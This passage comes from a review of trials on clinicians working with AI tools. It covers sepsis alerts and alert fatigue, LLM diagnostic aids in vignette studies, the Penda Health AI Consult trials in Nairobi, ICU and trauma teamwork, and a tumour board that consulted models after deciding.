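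| TREWS | 38 | 62 | Clinicians who assessed the alert |

The Epic figures count each patient once. The TREWS figure depends on clinicians' judgement at the time, so it may not be directly comparable with the others.

*Alert fatigue* means responding less to alerts after receiving many that needed no action. If a nurse took five minutes to check each patient the first Epic model flagged, she would spend more than eight hours on 100 alerts and find 12 patients with sepsis, some of whom doctors would already be treating. More than a quarter of the time, she would check ten patients in a row and find no sepsis. With TREWS, this would happen less than 1% of the time.

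Alert fatigue sets in when a machine is usually wrong, which is the opposite of what causes complacency. Like complacency, it may be a sensible way to divide attention, but it can lead people to ignore correct alerts too.

False alerts are common even with a good model, because most patients do not have the condition. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the new Epic model flagged only 4% of patients who did not have sepsis. But of every 1,000 patients in the analysis, only about 18 had sepsis. The model would flag 11 of them and about 39 of the other 982, so about one alert in five would be correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, the model was worse at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, but a higher share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

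Repeated alerts add to the burden. The Epic model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so the same patient can pass the threshold many times. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that 14.5% of the new version's alerts were correct when each hospital stay was counted once, but only about 4% were correct when every score was counted separately, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A hospital can silence further alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that silencing them for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the rest would still be wrong.

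How many alerts people can handle also depends on how busy they are. The University of Michigan switched off its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after it admitted its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

### Who gets the alert, and what they can do about it

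Accuracy probably explains part of the difference between TREWS and the first Epic model, but it cannot explain why the Copenhagen alerts had so little effect, even though accepting them would have required relatively few extra ambulances. It also matters whether the recipient learns something new from the alert. In Houston, the alerts went to people who were not yet involved in the case, such as the thrombectomy specialist. The Copenhagen dispatchers, however, were already questioning the caller, and a doctor who had just ordered antibiotics learned nothing from Epic's alert.

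The people who get the alert also need to be able to act on it. A stroke team can look at the scan on a phone and start getting the operating room ready, then stop if the alert turns out to be false. The right response to a high sepsis score is less clear. A nurse may have to examine the patient and wait for blood tests, and unnecessary antibiotics have harms of their own. The Copenhagen dispatchers could act immediately by sending an ambulance, so being able to act is not enough if people do not believe the alert.

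Preparation may have mattered too. Before the alerts began at each Houston hospital, the company's staff spent two days there helping people install the app and showing them how it worked. Use rose sharply when the alerts were switched on and stayed high for the rest of the trial.

These explanations fit the results, but no trial tested them separately. A stronger test would be to send the same alerts to different team members, or to keep the recipients the same and vary the alert threshold.

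### A tool that doctors have to open

All these systems send alerts unprompted. A tool that people have to open cannot interrupt them, but they may stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a tool that uses several language models to advise emergency doctors. The trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of an emergency department, only one of which had the tool.

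Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. Even so, use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. The odds that a doctor would open the tool fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor who opened it for two in three patients at the start of a shift would open it for about one in three after four hours and one in eight after eight hours.

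Yesil attributes the decline to tiredness. That could explain the fall within a shift, though the department may also have been busier at those times. Tiredness less easily explains why use fell over the four weeks, since doctors start each shift fresh. Perhaps the novelty wore off, or doctors learned which cases the tool helped with. The odds of their opening it were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they evidently chose when to use it.

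A tool that responds only when doctors open it protects them from alert fatigue, but it cannot help with a problem they have not thought to ask about. Doctors are also least likely to open it late in a shift, when they are most likely to overlook something. Developers can instead have a language model check clinical notes in the background and interrupt only when it finds a likely mistake, but they then have to decide how many false alarms doctors will tolerate.

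## Diagnosis with a language model: vignette trials and Nairobi clinics

A doctor can describe a patient to a language model and ask what might be wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this with vignettes, written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results. In an early trial, GPT-4 scored much higher than doctors did, but doctors who could consult it scored about the same as those who could not. Later trials that changed how doctors and the model worked together often had better results. A chain of clinics in Nairobi uses a language model during ordinary visits. It checks the record as staff type and interrupts them only over serious problems. Staff made fewer errors with it, but a randomised trial did not show that their patients did better.

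### Why GPT-4 did not help the doctors who had it

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 US doctors, about half of them still in specialist training. Each had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. The vignettes described real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the doctors could use their usual sources, such as Google or the medical reference service UpToDate. A randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT.

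For each patient, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the likeliest and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group had written them. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which could easily be due to chance. When the researchers themselves gave GPT-4 the same vignettes, its median score was 92%.

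Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted GPT-4 poorly. Its answers depend on the wording of the request, and the researchers had refined theirs beforehand. The doctors had no training in prompting, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT at most once before. A chatbot might also help more if it pointed out findings that did not fit the doctor's diagnosis. Doctors may also have seen good answers and rejected them. The trial did not test these explanations, which call for different remedies. Better prompts, for example, would not help a doctor who doesn't believe the answer.

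The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Only 4 of the 19 points for each vignette were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The rest were for naming plausible diagnoses and listing the evidence for and against them. A language model can write such lists in seconds, whereas a doctor who spends nine minutes on a case may consider a finding without writing it down. Some of GPT-4's lead could therefore come from fuller answers rather than better diagnoses. Doctors had also examined the patients and chosen which facts to include before GPT-4 received the cases, so a score of 92% does not mean that it could have replaced them.

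GPT-4 helped doctors more in a later trial, which tested how they decided what to do for a patient. According to *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors worked through five cases, and half of the doctors used GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review, reports that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. Perhaps doctors accept help more easily with a treatment plan because they can add a good suggestion without giving up any of their own. But the two trials also used different cases and scoring, so comparing them can't confirm this explanation.

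### Consulting the AI before or after making a diagnosis

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used the same six vignettes and the same scoring to test a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. The 70 doctors pasted in the whole vignette, so they did not have to think of a good question. The AI gave its own assessment and could then list where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticise both. Some doctors consulted it from the start. The others first answered using their usual sources, then pasted in their answers with the vignette and decided what to change.

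Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who consulted it second scored 75% before consulting it and 82% after. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with AI. This is augmentation without synergy, but the doctors came much closer to the AI's score than in the earlier trial.

Everett and colleagues changed several things at once, so the trial does not show which changes mattered. The doctors pasted in the full case, watched a demonstration, and received a structured comparison of the two opinions. They were also more used to AI than the doctors in 2023. Some of the second group's 7-point gain may have come from looking at a case twice, because no group reviewed its answers without AI.

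The order made no clear difference to the overall score. The group that consulted the AI first scored 3.0 points higher (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But it scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient.

One reason may be that the AI's second opinion was not independent. It was instructed to analyse the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the transcripts suggested that those answers influenced it. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of 29 cases from each group. The AI's own list included all three of a doctor's diagnoses for the same vignette in 48% of cases when it had seen them, but in only 3% when it had seen no doctor's diagnoses. A doctor could easily take such agreement as confirmation. Second readers of mammograms face a similar problem when they know the first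 reader's decision. With software, a simple remedy is to withhold the doctor's answers until the AI has given its own.

Consulting the AI first carries the opposite risk, that the doctor will accept its answer too readily. It also makes harm harder to detect, since nobody knows what the doctor would have thought alone. In the group that answered before consulting the AI, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the consultation and fell in 12.

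Other researchers call the two arrangements serial and concurrent use. In serial use, a doctor makes a diagnosis alone and then reviews it with the AI. In concurrent use, the AI helps from the start. *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of both on 82 difficult cases of hormonal and related diseases, using PULSE, a language model that also searches the medical literature. Working alone, PULSE put the right diagnosis first in 57% of cases, compared with 35% for junior specialists and 66% for the one senior specialist.

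In the serial arrangement, five junior specialists reconsidered their diagnoses after seeing PULSE's output. Each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses for which PULSE had suggested something else. Copying PULSE would not have corrected them all, because its first choice was wrong in 43% of the full set of cases. The doctors also sometimes adopted a wrong suggestion. Huang and colleagues say that few rigorous studies compare serial and concurrent use, and Everett's trial gives only a modest reason to prefer consulting the AI first.

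### Training doctors to expect errors

Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all been trained in AI literacy, which covers how to use AI systems and judge their output. The researchers gave doctors advice from a language model with errors deliberately included, and the errors still misled them.

The trial shows that doctors with this kind of training can still be misled by bad advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, trained students still followed many wrong instructions, but fewer than the other students did. To find out whether AI-literacy training has a similar benefit, researchers would need to randomly assign doctors to receive the training or not, then show both groups the same errors.

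As with the mammogram experiments, planted errors cannot show how often doctors would go wrong in practice. Everett's doctors improved more cases than they made worse because the AI was usually right. With a less accurate model, the same willingness to change their minds would have led to worse decisions.

### Certified software that saved time

ALLIANCE, a trial by Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues reported in September 2026, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model system that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. In the trial, 82 doctors from seven hospitals diagnosed difficult cases in rheumatology, which covers diseases of the joints and immune system (Yesil Science, *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Half had Prof. Valmed. The other half could use any resource except a language model, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Evaluation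 of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*.

| | With Prof. Valmed | With other resources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct main diagnosis before consulting anything | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Correct main diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Both groups improved by about the same amount, but the doctors with Prof. Valmed took less than half the time. ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that the software alone was also right in 33.3% of cases, so the doctors had little to gain by deferring to it. The doctors in Goh's trial had a much stronger model and still gained almost nothing, so the two trials probably show different problems despite their similar main results.

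Prof. Valmed included the right diagnosis among its three suggestions in 47.6% of cases. A doctor who always picked the right one when it was listed would have done much better than either group. Choosing between plausible diagnoses seems to have been the hard part, and a longer list doesn't help with that.

Yesil Science warns that such software could speed up "confident mistakes". The doctors in the trial were overconfident, but neither confidence nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so the trial gives no evidence that the software made them worse. Saving almost two minutes per case at the same accuracy would be useful in a busy clinic, but real patients take longer to assess than vignettes, so the saving might be a much smaller share of a visit.

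Two meta-analyses from 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, pooled trials of this kind. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) summarise both in *AI Consilium*. On several measures of diagnosis, clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone. The size of the gain varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. The meta-analyses also found substantial risks of bias, including publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals are more likely to publish favourable results. The true average gain may therefore be smaller. A hospital also cannot expect the average gain from its own tool, since the trials described here range from no gain to about ten points.

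### A visit to a clinic in Nairobi

Vignettes leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask and which tests to order. Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses a language model during real visits. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to chest pain, often with no senior colleague to consult.

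*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the tool, AI Consult, works. The officer first types the patient's main complaint and vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, into the electronic record. When she leaves that part of the form, the software sends what she has written to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of good and bad records. The answer comes back in under three seconds on average, while she carries on working.

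If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the officer can open or ignore. A serious one, such as missing vital signs, produces a red window that she must read and acknowledge before she can continue. The software repeats this check after she enters her notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medicines. In one example, a red alert led an officer to withdraw an unnecessary antibiotic prescription. The model checks the record again after such a change. The officer can also acknowledge the alert and change nothing.

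Penda had tried a version that officers had to open themselves, but they used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored good advice. For the new version, Penda first considered running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Penda later added the green tick because without it officers waited in case an alert was still coming.

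Alert fatigue was a danger here as well. Early versions raised a red alert whenever part of the patient's history was missing, and officers would have had to change their whole way of taking notes to avoid these alerts. Penda made the model more lenient by rewriting its instructions. Early on, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger a check of an unfinished section, which produced another red alert.

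Reviewers disagreed about how safe the first version was. Penda's own team checked 100 of its answers and judged none harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, a panel of doctors reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, which would have limited both the harm and the good the advice could do.

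The current version of the tool has had some successes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. A specialist confirmed a heart problem and started treatment. Njeri credits the tool and says that without it "that child would have just gone home". To learn how often the tool makes such a difference, researchers had to compare officers who had it with officers who did not.

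### Fewer errors in about 40,000 visits

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. The software also ran for the other half but recorded its alerts without showing them. Korom and colleagues then had 108 doctors rate the records of 5,666 visits, chosen at random from almost 40,000. The raters did not know the study was about an AI tool.

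| Part of the visit | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 4% |

The first three columns of figures cover March and April, after officers had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error. On these figures, the tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one in 18 visits and a treatment error in about one in 14.

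These results come from officers' written notes, and the tool made those notes longer. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A rater could not tell whether an officer had asked the patient more questions or only written down more of the answers. This matters most for history-taking, where the improvement was largest. Fuller notes are less likely to explain why officers prescribed fewer wrong medicines. The raters agreed with one another only moderately well, but random disagreement would make a real effect harder to see and would not normally create a false one.

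In the first month, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same share as in the other group, where officers couldn't see the alerts. Penda then began what it called active deployment, in which respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and managers coached officers who ignored it. Officers also saw how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers, and many were surprised. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group.

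Korom and colleagues credit this campaign with the larger reduction in errors after the first month. It probably helped, since officers clearly began to act on more alerts. But Penda had also made the software faster and improved its instructions during that month, and officers had gained practice. For diagnosis and treatment, the ranges of uncertainty for the two periods overlap. Running the campaign at only some of the clinics would test its effect better.

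Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which the model's first check of some part of the record was red also fell, from 45% at the start to 35% by the end. It did not fall in the other group. The officers may have learned to avoid the mistakes themselves, which is the reverse of deskilling, or they may have learned how to write notes that don't trigger a red alert. Penda did not test how they worked after losing the tool.

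Care improved, but visits took longer. A typical visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Patients' behaviour was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who had not, perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

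Penda found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but it reviewed two deaths in which following the alerts might have helped. In one, a young adult had chest pain, but the officer was in the group without the tool and could not see the alerts. In the other, the model produced several red alerts about an infant with low oxygen. The infant died early in the study, when red alerts did not always appear, and it is unclear whether the officer saw them.

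OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, employed several of the authors, and selected the doctors who rated the records. Those doctors didn't know which group each record came from, which gives some protection against bias. Korom and colleagues repeated the analysis with OpenAI's models as raters, and GPT-4.1's ratings showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the doctors' ratings. They acknowledge that the difference may be because a similar model had advised the officers, who could have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

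### Whether patients did better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that began four days after the first study ended. The trial assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. It had a different funder, the Gates Foundation. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two of the authors held stock options in Penda.

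The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned hospital care, and being harmed by a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which officers had the tool. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the direction of the result reversed, and the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool as without it (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment mattered because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Neither the raw nor the adjusted difference was statistically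 significant. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool's effect is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures. Its result makes a benefit that large unlikely, though a smaller one remains possible. A trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths.

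The small number of failures also helps reconcile this trial with the earlier study. Raters in 2025 found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most errors therefore had no serious consequences within two weeks. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does, and an unnecessary antibiotic may do harm later, by adding to drug resistance. A tool could prevent many such errors without changing how patients feel after 14 days.

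The officers' records improved again. The panel reviewed 2,000 visits and was more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when officers had the tool. But the tool did not make officers more likely to use antibiotics correctly in patients with a fever, or to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost 4 cents, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the tool. Visits took about 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time seen in the earlier study was not inevitable.

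Some of the officers without AI Consult may have used it in the months before the trial and learned from it, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups. Unlike Penda in the earlier study, Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to follow the advice. The trial therefore tested the tool as officers chose to use it, not what it could achieve if they acted on most of its alerts.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of the advice to be wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72% of cases. Automation bias cannot explain most of the decisions the panel faulted, since the advice was usually good and officers usually did not follow it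 fully. The officers had clicked to confirm that they had read the alerts. A model newer than GPT-4o might give better advice, but most of the advice that officers did not fully follow was already sound.

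## Intensive care, trauma and cancer teams: what happens to the talk between people

When a patient is critically ill, several people work at the bedside, and each notices different things. A nurse may see that one side of the chest has stopped moving while a doctor is reading the heart monitor. The team can use what the nurse saw only if the nurse mentions it, which may mean contradicting the doctor. Researchers use the term *speaking up* for voluntarily telling colleagues about ideas, problems or doubts. People often stay silent because they fear being wrong or causing conflict.

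A machine might make it easier for people to speak up by giving them evidence to point to, or it might leave them reading a screen instead of talking. In the better teams at a Swiss intensive care unit, people often voiced doubts just after consulting a machine. Finnish medical students with a chatbot seemed to talk less. German cancer specialists looked at AI advice only after reaching their own decisions, and the advice changed one decision in 17.

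### Intensive care teams and a self-adjusting ventilator

Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teaming*, observed 180 intensive care doctors and nurses during their yearly simulation training. They randomly assigned the participants to 45 teams of four, none of which had worked together before. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin with a pulse, a heartbeat and a moving chest. The scenario was a heart attack, several injuries and a collapsed lung, or septic shock.

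The "AI agent" in the study was a ventilator, a machine that helps a patient breathe. It continuously took measurements, such as the oxygen in the patient's blood, and adjusted each breath to suit, which doctors and nurses used to do themselves. It did not make diagnoses. Staff had to search its screen to get information from it. They all knew the machine well, with almost three years' experience using it on average.

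The later paper *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) calls the ventilator an "AI diagnostic agent", which suggests a system that names diseases. It also states that teams spoke up more often when they used the ventilator as a source of knowledge. The ventilator study did not show this, because it looked at what people did immediately after consulting the ventilator and had no teams without one.

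### Who asked whom, and what came next

A coder watched the videos and recorded 9,850 actions and remarks, noting who acted, towards whom and when. Each belonged to one of five kinds: asking a colleague for information, such as whether the patient's pulse was already slow; consulting the ventilator, which meant searching its screen for data; looking at other equipment; proposing a new hypothesis about the diagnosis; and speaking up, which here meant voicing doubt or contradicting a colleague.

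Two doctors scored each team's diagnosis and treatment against a checklist, and the researchers divided the teams into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring half. None of the five behaviours was significantly more common in either half. The higher-scoring teams consulted the ventilator slightly less often, about 16 times every 20 minutes compared with 19.

The researchers then examined which events directly followed which. In the higher-scoring teams, new hypotheses made up about 19% of recorded events. If the order of events were random, about 19% of the events right after a look at the ventilator would also be new hypotheses. The researchers compared the actual number with the expected one and expressed the difference as a z-value. A value above 1.96 means that one event followed the other more often than chance would easily explain, and a value below −1.96 means it did so less often.

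| First event | Next event | z-value, higher-scoring teams | z-value, lower-scoring teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting the ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Consulting the ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Asking a colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |
| Asking a colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |

In the higher-scoring teams, people who had just consulted the ventilator were more likely than expected to suggest a diagnosis or raise a doubt. After asking a colleague, people in both groups of teams were less likely than expected to do either, though the result for raising a doubt in the lower-scoring teams narrowly misses the threshold for significance. The paper reports a p-value of 0.012 beside the value of 1.55, which would make it significant, but 1.55 is below the paper's threshold. The two groups therefore differ clearly in raising doubts and less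 clearly in suggesting diagnoses.

### Why the ventilator may not be the cause

Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people feel safer voicing a doubt when it rests on information from a machine, because they are less afraid of personal blame. A participant in *Are We On Track?* (2025), a study of AI in meetings, similarly said that the AI "prompted us to reconsider a point without anyone feeling attacked". Bienefeld and colleagues also warn that people who hide behind the technology may keep other, equally valid doubts to themselves.

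The ventilator may also have helped simply by providing evidence. In one of the study's examples, a team member disputes a diagnosis by telling the others to look at the breathing patterns on the ventilator, and adds that the right lung does not sound clear. Colleagues can check both. An ordinary monitor might provide equally useful evidence. The coder also recorded when team members looked at other equipment, but the paper does not report whether they tended to raise hypotheses or doubts afterward, so it cannot show that the ventilator's AI made any difference.

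The negative figures for colleagues are also less discouraging than they look, because the analysis counted only the event that immediately followed. People who ask about a patient's history usually have several questions, so the next event is often another question, while people who have finished studying a screen are more likely to have a conclusion to report. The analysis also would not count an idea that a colleague's answer prompted three remarks later.

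Skill could explain the difference between the better and worse teams. An experienced doctor is more likely to see what a reading implies, say so, and treat the patient correctly, whatever machine she is using. Bienefeld and colleagues acknowledge that their study cannot establish cause and that doing so would take a randomised trial.

### Student trauma teams with a chatbot

*Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students* (Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi, 2026) reports a small randomised trial of a very different tool, the free version of ChatGPT-4o mini. In early 2025, 41 final-year students in Finland worked through 18 trauma scenarios in eight teams. Four of the teams, chosen at random, had ChatGPT on a laptop. They could ask it anything at any time, and nobody showed them how to use it.

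In each scenario, the students watched a short video, then treated a mannequin or simple model and answered questions. The facilitator who ran the session rated their teamwork from 1 to 5, based on how many of them spoke, whether they took turns, and how well they made decisions together. The four teams without the chatbot all scored 5, and the four with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5. The difference was not statistically significant, since all three scores below 5 would fall in the same group about one time in seven even if the chatbot had no effect.

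The facilitators noted behavior that may have lowered the scores. Students with the chatbot often turned to the laptop or read the chatbot's answer in silence, while the other teams talked their cases through. The teams with the chatbot also often left a decision to it with little discussion or checking. They took about as long overall as the other teams, probably because reading replaced talking.

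Every team was right in 14 of the 18 scenarios. The groups differed on the other four:

| Task | Correct without the chatbot | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| List what each compartment of the lower leg contains | 2 of 4 teams | 4 of 4 teams |
| Describe how surgeons fix a broken shin bone with a metal nail | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Identify and rank the complications of that operation | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
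| Say when a patient with a chest drain needs open chest surgery | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In total, the teams without the chatbot were right 67 times out of 72 and those with it 60 times, which again is not a statistically significant difference. But all four teams with the chatbot succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks, which could happen if it gave them all the same good list of anatomy and the same poor advice on surgery. In Skitka's cockpit experiment, a second person gave little protection against errors when both relied on the same aid, and a team of five students who all read the same chatbot answer may be no better protected.

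The researchers did not keep the chatbot's answers, so nobody can check whether it caused the three shared failures. They noticed several factual errors in its replies, and they think these were partly because all the teams wrote to it in Finnish. ChatGPT-4o mini was also a small model, and much better ones are now available. A better model would probably give fewer wrong answers, but students might still read its answers in silence.

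The teamwork scores also need caution. The facilitators could see which teams had a laptop, and the rating scale was simple and had not been validated. The scale also rewards talking, so a team that reads quietly will score lower even if it reaches a good decision. Shaikh and Eppich (2026), in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming*, note that even the established scales for medical teams were designed for people working with people. They do not measure whether a team got useful information from an AI or was right to overrule it.

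Gustafsson and colleagues call the trial exploratory. They did not choose a main outcome in advance, and they registered the study on the last day of data collection. Their finding that students' confidence rose more without the chatbot looks fragile, because *Large Language Models in Surgical Escape Room Simulations* (2025), an earlier account of what appears to be the same trial, found no significant difference. In a quiz four weeks later, students who had worked without the chatbot answered 89% of questions correctly and those who had used it answered 84%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

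### A cancer board that decided first

A tumour board is a meeting in which specialists from several fields agree on a treatment for each cancer patient. Researchers often test AI for tumour boards by comparing a model's recommendations with a board's past decisions, as *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* does. Such comparisons measure agreement but don't show how the advice would affect a board's discussion.

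Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, brought two language models into real meetings at a hospital in Mainz, Germany. The models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, so patients' data never left the hospital. They produced recommendations for 17 patients before the board met. The board, usually 11 or 12 specialists, discussed each patient and reached a decision without knowing which cases the models had assessed. It saw the models' recommendations only after it had decided.

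An ethics committee required the hospital's doctors to follow this order so that the models' output would not influence the decision. The committee also allowed the board to change its decision only if a model's output revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

In one case, gemma-3-12b pointed out an unexpected scan finding that nobody had followed up, and the board added a follow-up examination to its recommendation. With so few patients, the true share of decisions that such models would improve could be anywhere from almost none to 29%.

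Much of the other advice was poor. Each model's first choice of treatment matched the board's in only six or seven of the 17 cases. Specialists judged the advice potentially dangerous in 27% of their ratings for gemma-3-12b and 17% for gpt-oss-20b. In some cases, a model mistook a biopsy for an operation to remove the tumour. For five patients, gpt-oss-20b required another scan before recommending anything further.

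Because the board had already decided, it was well placed to recognise bad advice. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors' answers seem to have influenced the AI. The board's opinion could not influence the models in this way, because they had finished running before the meeting. The two opinions were therefore independent, except that both were based on the same patient records.

The arrangement may also have made the board too reluctant to change its decisions. Specialists thought the advice could improve the decision in 30% of ratings for gemma-3-12b and 23% for gpt-oss-20b, yet they changed only one decision. Buhr and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may find it hard to change a decision they have just made. The committee's rule would have had a similar effect, since it did not let them change their minds on a matter of judgement. Researchers would need to show some boards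 the advice before they decide to find out how much the order mattered.

The one useful contribution was a reminder about an unfinished examination, which a model could give before the meeting. Buhr and colleagues suggest using models to check referrals for missing tests, so the board has everything it needs when it meets. The specialists would still debate the treatment themselves.

### A narrow role, an open chatbot or a late opinion

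Experiments outside medicine provide evidence that AI can affect how people talk to one another. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) had people answer customer complaints with a version of ChatGPT that wrote either warmly or formally. Its language carried over into their later conversations with another person. In a second experiment, a voice assistant affected what groups of three or four people paid attention to and how close-knit they were. Such effects appeared even when people did not much trust the AI. A machine could therefore plausibly have changed how the hospital teams talked too, though these experiments do not show whether a team will talk more or less.

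The Swiss and Finnish results may not conflict. The Swiss study measured what people said after consulting the ventilator, not whether it made them talk more overall. Both machines may have reduced conversation, and the better Swiss teams may have made good use of what remained.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that people had to work out and discuss what the ventilator's readings meant, while the chatbot could give them a conclusion. Shaikh and Eppich write that people in teams with AI tend to revert to brief exchanges about the task, as the Finnish students seem to have done.

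Familiarity probably mattered as well. The Swiss staff had used the ventilator for years and knew what it could tell them, so it had a clear place in the team's transactive memory. The students did not know where ChatGPT was reliable. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, concluded that teams with AI work best when people can form accurate expectations of it, although it did not assess the quality of each study. However, a narrow, familiar role is not enough. The lower-scoring Swiss teams knew the same ventilator and consulted it at least as often, but did not speak up more often than usual afterwards.

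Keeping the AI's advice until the end protects a discussion most directly, because the advice cannot replace talk that has already happened. This worked in Mainz even with weak models, and added only a few minutes per patient. Emergency teams do not always have that long; the Finnish teams typically recognised and dealt with a tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air squeezes the lungs and heart, in about 15 seconds. For decisions that fast, a team could instead ask one member to read the chatbot's answer aloud and another to say whether it fits the patient. Researchers could test this by giving every team the same chatbot and asking only half of them to do this.

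## Group decisions with an AI facilitator

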